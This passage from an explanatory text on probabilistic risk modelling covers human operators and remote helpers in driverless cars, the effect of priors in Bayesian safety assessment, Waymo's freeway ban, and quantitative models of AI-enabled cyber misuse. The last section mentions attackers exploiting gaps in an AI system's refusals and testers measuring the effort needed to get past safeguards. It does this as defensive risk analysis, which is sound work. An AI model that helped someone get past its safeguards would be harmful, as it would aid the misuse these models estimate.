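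Uber's own decisions also changed the failure rate. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who took notes on a laptop and could also spot hazards. About five months before the crash, Uber removed this person and gave the note-taking to the driver, which let it run more cars. An engineer who had measured the failure rate with two people in the car would have had to measure it again.

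Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But it checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and recorded only the checks that found a violation. Calculating a violation rate would also require the total number of checks.

### Modelling where the operator looks

A behavioural model replaces the constant with a description of what the person does, and engineers fit its parameters to recordings. Uber could have fitted such a model, because its cars already had cameras facing the operator.

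A simple version has the operator alternate between watching the road and looking away. Suppose a hazard leaves 3 seconds to start braking, roughly as in Tempe, and the operator needs 1 second to react once she is looking. She fails if she is looking away when the hazard appears and does not look up within 2 seconds. If she spends a fraction *a* of the time looking away, in glances of *L* seconds each, then for glances longer than 2 seconds

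P(fail) = *a* × (*L* − 2) / *L*

With *a* at one third, as in the Tempe video, glances of 1 second never cause a failure. Glances of 6 seconds cause one 22% of the time. If every glance lasted 26.5 seconds, as one did when the operator passed the crash site earlier in the trip, the figure would be 31%. So the total time spent looking away, which is the obvious thing to measure, is not enough to predict the risk. (The formula leaves out hazards that appear just before she looks down, so it is slightly optimistic.)

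This kind of model can help with design decisions. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds. If the chime cut every glance to 3 seconds and nothing else changed, the failure rate would be 11%. That is a strong assumption, because operators might start to rely on the chime and look away more often. Recordings from before the chime was installed contain no evidence about this, so the company would have to refit the model after installation.

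### Remote helpers for robotaxis

Many driverless cars now have no one in the driver's seat, and people in an office help when the software is uncertain, mostly by answering questions rather than driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects seven companies' answers about these helpers. Average one-way delays between car and helper ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its helpers in the United States and 250 for those overseas.

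A behavioural model of this work would have to include how often the cars ask for help, because that determines how busy the helpers are. All seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures to set an upper limit for one of them. In February, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week, or no more than 106 seconds of a helper's time per ride on average. If each request takes 30 seconds, the cars could be asking for help anywhere from almost never to about three times per ride.

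In a recent case, a helper also made things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then asked a remote helper whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit, and the investigation is not finished.

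The senator's office doubts the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and this case supports that doubt. It gives less support to the office's concern about overseas staff, because the helper was in Michigan.

The robot program cannot represent such an event, because its operator can only catch the software's mistakes. Suppose the operator can also tell a stopped robot to go, and wrongly does so after 1 in 1,000 correct stops. Out of a million crossings, the software correctly stops for 19,800 vehicles, so the operator would send the robot in front of about 20 of them. The software and the operator both miss the same number of vehicles. If 10% of the operator's wrong commands end in a collision, as with the vehicles they both miss, the total risk doubles to 4 in a million.

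### Allowing a range of behaviour

When the modellers don't know how a person will behave, they can use nondeterminism and leave the choice open, as Watson and colleagues did for the order of light and dark stretches on a taxiway. Any claim then has to hold for everything the person might do. In the first robot program, which treats the failures as independent, the operator's line becomes:

```
catch    = choose from [0.50, 0.95]     # no probabilities given
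uncaught = draw Bernoulli(1 - catch)
```

The risk is 0.02 × 0.01 × (1 − catch) × 0.10, where catch is the fraction of misses the operator catches. This is 10 in a million if the operator catches 50% of misses and 1 in a million if the operator catches 95%. The company can claim only that the risk is at most 10 in a million, or one collision a year.

Using a range is more honest than using a constant because nobody has to invent a number. It also protects the company against some oversights. In the rain program, the operator catches 50% of misses in rain and 94% in dry weather. Both rates are within the range, so that program's 6 in a million is under the limit of 10 in a million, even though the engineer who wrote the range never thought of rain.

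The protection works only if the range holds in every condition. If the operator catches 50% on average but nothing in rain, the risk is 15 in a million. The range is therefore also an assumption, and a reviewer should ask what supports its lower end. The Tempe operator could have caught almost nothing while she was looking at her phone.

The resulting range may be too wide to use. The company's limit of 0.5 collisions a year, or 5 in a million, falls in the middle of it, so the model can't be used to determine whether the robots are safe enough. Replacing `choose` with a uniform draw would give a single figure, 5.5 in a million, but would add a belief that nobody holds. Widening the range to include an operator who catches nothing doesn't help either, because it raises the upper bound to 20 in a million, which is the risk with no operator at all.

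Modellers can also represent pedestrians and other drivers by listing their possible behaviours, but they can leave one out. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. A proof that the car was safe for every behaviour on the software's list would not have covered the woman it hit.

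Some claims hold across a range of human behaviour. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how the standard emergency braking that Uber had switched off would have responded to 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the driver's attention. The result is still limited, because Volvo also assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed.

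The robot company has no such backup, so it needs the operator. It can still turn the range into a requirement it can check. The risk stays within the limit if the operator catches at least 75% of the vehicles the software misses. The software misses about 20 a year. If the operator catches 18 of them, the true catch rate could still be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence, so the company would need 19 catches or more than a year of records. It could get more data by staging misses, but an operator who expects drills will probably watch more closely than one who doesn't.

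## How the choice of prior changes the result

The robot company has only about 20 missed vehicles a year as data, so it will learn slowly how many its operators catch. Until it has seen more of them, any estimate will depend partly on the prior, which represents what the company believed before collecting data. Priors have the most influence when failures are rare, as they are in the systems that look safest.

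### One test record, three answers

Suppose engineers fit new brakes to the campus shuttle, and it stops in all 300 trials. They need a prior to estimate the failure rate, because the rate could still be above zero.

A common choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. It gives a failure rate *x* a density proportional to *x*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹. If the trials are independent and share one failure rate, the likelihood of *k* failures in *n* trials is proportional to *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives

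posterior ∝ *x*ᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so

mean rate after the trials = (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore has the same effect on the mean as *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes. Here are the results for three priors:

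| Prior | Mean before the trials | Mean after 300 trials, no failures | Chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 200, no failures | Mean after 300 trials, 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 22% | 0.103 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0017 | 8% | 0.101 |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 1% | 0.100 |

Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior from the election example. Beta(0.5, 0.5), called the Jeffreys prior, is a common default in statistics. Beta(0.1, 1) favours low rates.

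After 30 failures in 300 trials, the three means agree to within 3%. With no failures, they differ by a factor of ten, and a shuttle with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 would pass under Beta(0.1, 1) but fail under the other two priors. The means would still differ by a factor of ten after 3,000 trials without a failure, at 0.00033, 0.00017 and 0.00003, because without failures the mean is roughly *a*/*n*. With a single failure in the original 300 trials, the highest mean would be less than twice the lowest.

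### Where a prior can come from

The best source for a prior is a record of similar systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification turned out to be free of safety faults, and allowing for doubts about the data. For a new kind of system there may be few such records, so engineers have to ask experts.

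Turning an expert's answer into a prior (elicitation) is hard because different priors can fit the same answer. Suppose a brake engineer is 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Both Beta(1, 2301) and Beta(0.1, 267) fit that statement. After 300 trials without a failure, they give mean rates of 0.00038 and 0.00018. After 10,000, the means are about 0.00008 and 0.00001, and the ratio between them has grown from about two to about eight.

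A second question to the engineer, about the median failure rate, can help the modeller choose between the two priors. The true rate is as likely to be above the median as below it. The median is about 1 in 3,300 under Beta(1, 2301) and about 1 in 450,000 under Beta(0.1, 267). If the engineer finds one of these figures absurd, the modeller can reject that prior. If neither seems absurd, the engineer's knowledge isn't enough to choose between the priors, and the modeller should run the program with both.

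When experts disagree, running the program with each expert's prior before averaging them is useful, because the average can hide a disagreement that would change the decision. Modellers can also test the experts on questions with known answers. The same applies when language models play the experts, as in some recent work on AI risk.

Modellers can also run the program before giving it any data to see whether its predictions are believable, which statisticians call a prior predictive check. Under the flat prior, half of the simulated shuttles fail more than half of their 300 trials. Under the Jeffreys prior, a fifth of them fail at least 90% of the time. These defaults are far from neutral, because nobody would have built the shuttle if they had expected it to fail that often. Even under Beta(0.1, 1), 7% of the simulated shuttles fail more than half of their trials.

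The check is less useful for choosing between sensible priors. Under the brake engineer's two priors, 88% and 93% of simulated shuttles pass all 300 trials, and both figures are plausible. The check is even less useful for road deaths, because a million test miles would almost certainly pass without a death whether the prior is centred on one death per 100 million miles or one per 10 billion.

### 275 million miles

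In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. At a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatality is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʳⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

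At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock (quoted in Fortune, 2016). The estimate persuaded many researchers that road testing alone could not settle the question before cars went into service.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no prior. It measures how surprising a clean record would be if the cars were no safer than people, not the probability that they are safer. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who starts from the flat prior needs the same distance to within a mile. So anyone who reads the 275 million miles as "a 95% chance that the cars are at least as safe as people" has in effect adopted a prior under which a rate of one death every two miles is as plausible as any other.

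Other priors give very different distances for the same claim:

| Starting belief | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 275 million |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 176 million |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 53 million |
| 90% sure the car is 100 times safer than people, worst case | 69 million |
| 10% sure the car is 100 times safer than people, worst case | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the two worst cases by conservative Bayesian inference, which the next part explains.

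Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's 2016 test. This does not complete the test, which also requires that there be no fatalities and that the system and its driving conditions stay the same. Waymo has kept expanding to new places, and its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

For less severe crashes, there is now enough data that the prior barely matters. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, so changing *a* in the prior from 1 to 0.1 lowers the estimate by only half a percent. Waymo's crashes with a serious injury or death are 95% rarer than those of human drivers, which implies only about three. With so few crashes, the same change in the prior lowers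 the estimated rate by more than a fifth, although the rate is far below the human one with either prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer can use a set of priors instead of one and report the range of results, a method called robust Bayesian analysis. For the shuttle's 300 trials, the three Beta priors give estimates from 0.0003 to 0.0033. The width of this range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior.

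But the choice of those three priors is arbitrary. Conservative Bayesian inference instead starts from a belief that an assessor can defend and gives the worst result across all priors consistent with that belief. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) places the method within robust Bayesian analysis and the related study of imprecise probabilities.

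Suppose the assessor can defend only one statement, a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most *p*, a less demanding limit than ε. A system with failure rate *x* has a chance of (1 − *x*)ⁿ of producing such a record. The worst prior is the one for which this record supports the claim least:

- The probability θ has to be at or below ε. The record supports it least if all of it is at ε, the highest rate allowed.
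- The remaining probability, 1 − θ, can be anywhere above ε. It does the most damage just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be.

Bayes' rule then gives

worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With ε = 0.0001, *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000 trials, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.905 and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.368. A prior confidence of 0.9 then gives a result of 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) = 0.957, while a prior confidence of 0.5 gives 0.711. These figures agree with the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove, which also covers records with failures.

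In both cases, the trials multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 0.905 / 0.368, or about 2.5. For rare failures, the number of trials needed to reach a confidence *c* is therefore about

*n* ≈ [ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (*p* − ε)

This formula gives the two worst cases in the table of miles. It also shows how much of the 69-million-mile result comes from the prior. The assessor is 90% sure before the car drives a mile, and the driving only raises this to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no driving. So a reviewer should spend most of their time on the argument for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this argument could rest on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

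The method can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the record. If the assessor knows only that the rate is probably at most ε, say 1 in 10,000, then the rate could be exactly 1 in 10,000, and no clean record rules that out. The assessor can add further beliefs but has to justify them.

The worst-case prior also depends on the claim being assessed, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing it for other claims. Suppose the assessor, again 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0001, runs 1,000 trials without a failure. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a rate of at most 0.01 yields an expected rate of 0.00010, but another prior consistent with the same belief yields 0.00014. An engineer who treated the first prior as the worst case for every claim would therefore understate the expected rate.

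"Worst case" refers only to the prior, so the model's other assumptions can still be too optimistic. For example, the formula assumes that trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials were 100 groups of ten near-copies that always passed or failed together, they would count as 100 trials, and confidence would fall from 0.957 to 0.908. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that trials are independent. It treats the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown.

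### One failure rate or several

Another assumption is that every mile carries the same risk. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. When a car moves to a new city, they use a separate rate for each city and ask the assessor how likely the new city is to be no more dangerous than the old one.

The number of miles a company must drive in a new city depends heavily on how sure it is that the city is no more dangerous than the last one. Suppose the company has driven the 69 million miles it needed in city A. If it is 99% sure that city B is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles there. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the 69 million it would have needed by starting in B with the original belief. This is because the worst prior assigns the 20% doubt to the possibility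 that the car is almost perfect in A and just fails the standard in B, and clean miles in A make that possibility more likely.

A later paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), applies the same idea to seasons. It combines clean records from winter and summer on the assumption that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. A reviewer can easily see that assumption and dispute it, for instance by pointing out that there may be more cyclists in summer.

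In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) argues for a separate accident rate in each operating condition. He weights these rates by the operational profile to get an overall rate, and treats the profile as unknown too.

Popov's example has five conditions and a fleet that drives 500 miles without an accident. Each condition's accident rate has its own Beta prior. The profile, which is the share of miles driven in each condition, has a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. This Dirichlet prior is equivalent to having already seen 100 miles, split 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 between the conditions. Popov updates it by adding the new miles driven in each condition.

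| Condition | Prior for accident rate | Mean rate before | Mean rate after | New miles | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 0.0066 | 0.0047 | 127 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 123 | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 109 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 76 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 65 | 10% | 12.5% |

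Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives an overall mean of 0.00229 accidents per mile before the driving and 0.00245 after it. The estimate rises by 7% after 500 miles without an accident, even though the rate in every condition falls, because the driving has shifted towards condition 1, the most dangerous. If the shares had stayed the same, the mean would have fallen to 0.00195. This can't happen in a model with a single rate, where driving without an accident always lowers the estimate.

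The increase depends on another prior, the one for the profile. Popov gave it a weight of only 100 miles, so 500 new miles easily outweigh it. If he had given the same shares a weight of 10,000 miles, the overall mean would have fallen to 0.00198. A reviewer would therefore want to know how well the company knew its driving mix beforehand.

The reason the mix changed also matters. If customers are taking more trips in condition 1, the company should update the profile. If engineers tested there because it is dangerous, the test miles are good evidence about the accident rate in condition 1 but poor evidence about how often customers will encounter it. Popov warns that the mix in testing can differ from the mix in service.

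The accident rates in Popov's examples are far too high for a modern robotaxi. They imply an accident about every 436 miles, whereas Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. Popov calls the examples contrived, but the mechanism they illustrate works the same way at lower rates. He has published his code as *Multivariate Bayesian Inference for safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), so others can try more realistic priors.

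Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025) combines accident rates learned from the whole fleet with each car's own mix of driving conditions. Its example with five conditions includes two identical cars, neither of which has had an accident. The car that drove mostly in conditions 3 and 4 has an expected accident rate of 0.0019, while the car that spent 45 of its 100 miles in condition 1 has a rate of 0.0026, over a third higher.

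### Is the conservative method conservative?

Popov also tested conservative Bayesian inference on the five-condition example, once with no accidents and once with two. The table shows the confidence that the overall accident rate is at most 0.002 per mile. This confidence was 0.412 before the driving.

| Method | After no accidents | After two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, single rate | 0.412 | 0.00003 |
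| Full prior, single rate | 0.560 | about 0.3 |
| Full prior, separate rates | 0.361 | 0.336 |

Two of these figures are corrections of Popov's. For the conservative method after no accidents, he gives 0.536, but he gets this by treating a 41% belief that the rate is at most 0.002 as a belief that it is at most 0.001. For the full single-rate prior after two accidents, he repeats the figure for no accidents, which can't be right because two accidents in 500 miles is nearly twice what the prior predicts. The 0.3 given here is an approximate recalculation.

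Popov's first finding still holds after the corrections. Without accidents, the conservative method gives slightly more confidence than his condition-by-condition model, 0.412 against 0.361. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees the lowest result only among priors for a single rate, so the result may not be conservative if a single rate is the wrong model. Popov's model is not accurate either, since it assumes that good driving in one condition is no evidence about any other. The single-rate model makes the opposite assumption, that a mile in one condition is as informative about every other condition as about that one, which Popov finds harder to justify.

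After two accidents, the conservative method becomes so pessimistic that Popov doubts it is useful in practice. The assessor has to state the lowest physically possible accident rate, which Popov sets at 1 in 100,000. Once there have been accidents, the worst prior puts all the probability that favours the claim at that rate. Two accidents in 500 miles would be almost impossible at such a low rate, so confidence in the claim collapses.

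The result depends heavily on that lower limit. If the assessor could justify a limit of 1 in 2,000, the confidence after two accidents would be 0.06 instead of 0.00003. Popov's full prior gives almost no probability to rates below 1 in 2,000, but the conservative method doesn't use that information unless the assessor states it.

Zhao and colleagues defended the conservative method's pessimism in 2020. In one of their examples, with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, while the other methods require between 5 and 6.4 billion. They say the stricter requirement serves public safety, because a complete prior can contain optimistic assumptions that nobody noticed or justified. They add that an assessor with more evidence can include it as a further constraint and get a less pessimistic result.

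That defence is reasonable for a system that should almost never fail, such as a reactor shutdown system, where even one failure is a reason to stop and investigate. It is weaker for a fleet of cars, which will have some accidents however good it is. A method that discards nearly all confidence after two accidents does little to help a regulator tell a good fleet from a poor one, unless the assessor can justify a much tighter lower limit.

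### Waymo's freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May.

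Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year. Until then, the cars could use freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

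The DMV called the intrusions "an imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo's fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These can both be true because the 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and the human crash figures used for comparison exclude freeways. The record also counts a car's miles as accident-free if it enters a construction site without hitting anything.

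Suppose 1% of Waymo's miles went past freeway roadworks, and the cars had 10 injury crashes per million miles there, 15 times their average. If the rate on all other miles were 0.58, the fleet average would still be 0.67, so nobody could detect the problem from the average alone.

Averages over cities can mislead in the same way. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and count a different kind of crash.

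Estimating a separate rate for each condition would expose such differences, but each estimate would rest on less data. Suppose only one mile in 1,000 went past freeway roadworks. Waymo would have about 271,000 such miles, and if none of them included an injury crash, the estimated rate would be 3.7 per million miles with *a* = 1 and 0.37 with *a* = 0.1. The first is about the same as the human rate on city streets and the second is a tenth of it. Even with hundreds of millions of miles in total, Waymo would have an estimate that depended heavily on the prior, as the shuttle engineers' did after 300 trials.

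As with the delivery robots' uncaught misses, it would help to count something more frequent than crashes, such as entries into closed construction zones. The DMV acted on those entries without waiting for an injury. A modeller who uses them still has to estimate how many lead to a crash, and that estimate needs its own prior.

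## Risk models for general-purpose AI

Waymo can count its crashes and look up where its cars were driving. A company about to release a general-purpose AI system, which people may use for anything from schoolwork to hacking, has no comparable record for the harms that worry regulators most.

A general-purpose AI system has no fixed environment to model. Engineers can list the roads and weather a robotaxi will meet, but users keep finding new uses for a chatbot. Some users also look for weaknesses, and a criminal who finds a gap in the system's safeguards will keep using it. Suppose the system refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 60% in a rare language that accounts for 1% of requests. The average refusal rate is 98.6%, but an attacker who knows about the gap faces a refusal rate of only 60%. An average over conditions is therefore a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse.

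AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on capability and list the precautions to take when a system reaches them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI argue that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the damage also depends on how many people want to cause it, what they could do without AI and how well their targets defend themselves. Murray and colleagues propose combining capability and these other factors in a probabilistic model.

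### The SaferAI method

The modellers first combine types of attacker, target and attack into possible scenarios. Their examples from cybersecurity give 560 combinations. They keep those that are plausible, common in the past, distinct from one another and likely to become more dangerous with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments.

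Next, they split each scenario into factors:

annual damage = attacker groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

They split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' tactics into 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. An attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario succeeds.

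The third stage is a baseline estimate of each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The figures come from police and industry reports and past cases, and an outside expert reviews them. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

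The modellers then use two benchmarks as measurable indicators of how much AI would help. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to report. The modellers assign each factor one of the two benchmarks.

No data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the fifth stage relies on expert judgement. The modellers pick five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they ask experts what value a factor would take if that task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers and then answer again. With ten factors, each expert gives 50 sets of estimates per round.

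Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario. It took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

Finally, they fit a distribution to each answer and run a simulation. In simplified form, the program is:

```
expert  = draw one expert at random
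groups  = draw from expert's distribution for attacker groups
tries   = draw from expert's distribution for attempts per group
success = 1
for each step in the attack:
    success = success * (draw from expert's distribution for the step)
damage  = draw from expert's distribution for damage per success
return groups * tries * success * damage
```

Each run takes all its estimates from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. All the randomness is epistemic, so the result describes how unsure the experts are about average annual damage, rather than how much damage varies from year to year.

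### Ransomware against small companies

The scenario that the human experts studied involves criminal groups of about ten people. They break into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web software, copy its data, encrypt its machines and demand a ransom. The baseline has 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. The chance of success is 6.4%, the product of nine uncertain steps, such as 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the final encryption. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. The baseline is therefore

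10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues publish their reasons for each number, so a reader can check them. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three estimates. The first, 150, is based on how much work ten people can do. The other two, 350 and 400, come from dividing the number of successes such groups have or need by an assumed success rate of 10%. But the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, and dividing by that instead gives about 550 and 625. Both exceed the modellers' upper limit of 500, and either would roughly triple the baseline.

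There is also evidence for the lower figure. Assuming that all ransomware criminals earn about the same, the modellers scaled up their estimate to the whole group and got $600 million a year in ransoms. The reported total for 2024 was $813 million. The same calculation with 550 attempts gives over $1.6 billion. The conflict remains unresolved, but a reviewer now knows that it concerns how often these groups succeed, which a report that called the risk "moderate" would not have revealed.

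### What the models say AI adds

The AI-simulated experts also made estimates for this scenario. The table gives the most likely value of each quantity, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
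| Annual damage | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The criminals' success rates of 6.4% without AI and 1.6% with it measure different things, so they don't show that AI lowers the chance of success. The 6.4% is the product of the best guesses for the steps, while the 1.6% is the peak of a very lopsided distribution for the whole attack. Multiplying the most likely values for the steps gives 11% with the AI of late 2025 and 14% with the stronger AI.

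The uncertainty about damage is much larger than the effect of better AI. For late-2025 AI, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving to the stronger AI only doubles the most likely value.

The human experts expected AI to add far more damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' estimates for individual attack steps were within 6% of each other on average. The gap came from quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The other eight models use only simulated experts, so their estimates may be too low as well.

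Across the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI raised the estimated risk in seven, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It lowered the risk in espionage and in ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Another is an artefact of the method. For quantities such as damage, the fitted distribution has the mean

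(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, with a mean of 24. If a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range of 8 to 20, the mean falls to 13. The expert predicted an increase, but the modelled risk falls by almost half because the new range is narrower. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

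### Thresholds, bands and safeguards

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, but it starts from a decision a government might have to make about whether the risk is high enough to pause a release or order an audit. Existing rules are vague about this. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how probable the harm must be.

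A small network with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator will act if the chance of a billion-dollar attack this year exceeds 5%. There is a 60% chance that a new AI system can write working attacks on unpatched software, and a 50% chance that most companies patch quickly. If the system has the capability, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 2% with quick patching and 10% with slow patching. If it lacks the capability, the chance is 1%. The overall risk is then 4%. If tests show that the system has the capability, the risk rises to 6% and the regulator acts. A campaign that raised the chance of quick patching to 80% would then lower the risk to 3.6%.

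The SaferAI models hold defences fixed, so they cannot show the effect of such a campaign. But the network cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other, because its arrows cannot form loops. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their paper on the expert workshop.

Both approaches examine risks that somebody has already thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) put more effort into finding risks. They go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the system is good at something or bad at it. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and from harms back to the system. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance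 that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

They report the result as a wide band of probabilities instead of a single number. The evidence would hardly support anything more precise, since the SaferAI estimate for one type of ransomware spans a factor of 200. Murray and colleagues object that such a broad search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a model like these, though not a safety case itself, could form part of one. A hypothetical developer hires testers to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. A quantitative model then computes how much that effort would deter misuse, and therefore how much risk remains. The developer reruns the model during deployment as new evidence comes in.

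A toy risk model might assume that 100 people a year would try to use the system for a serious attack, that half of those still trying give up for every 20 hours of work the safeguards add, and that 1% of those who get past the safeguards carry out an attack. Without safeguards, the model predicts one attack a year. If testers need 60 hours to get past the safeguards, the model predicts that only an eighth of the people persist, which means one attack every eight years. If somebody then posts a working method online, the time needed drops to almost zero and the risk returns to about one attack a year.

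The SaferAI models leave safeguards out and assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues say they could add the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards as another factor. A model like the one in the safety case could estimate that chance.

### Finding the step people disagree about

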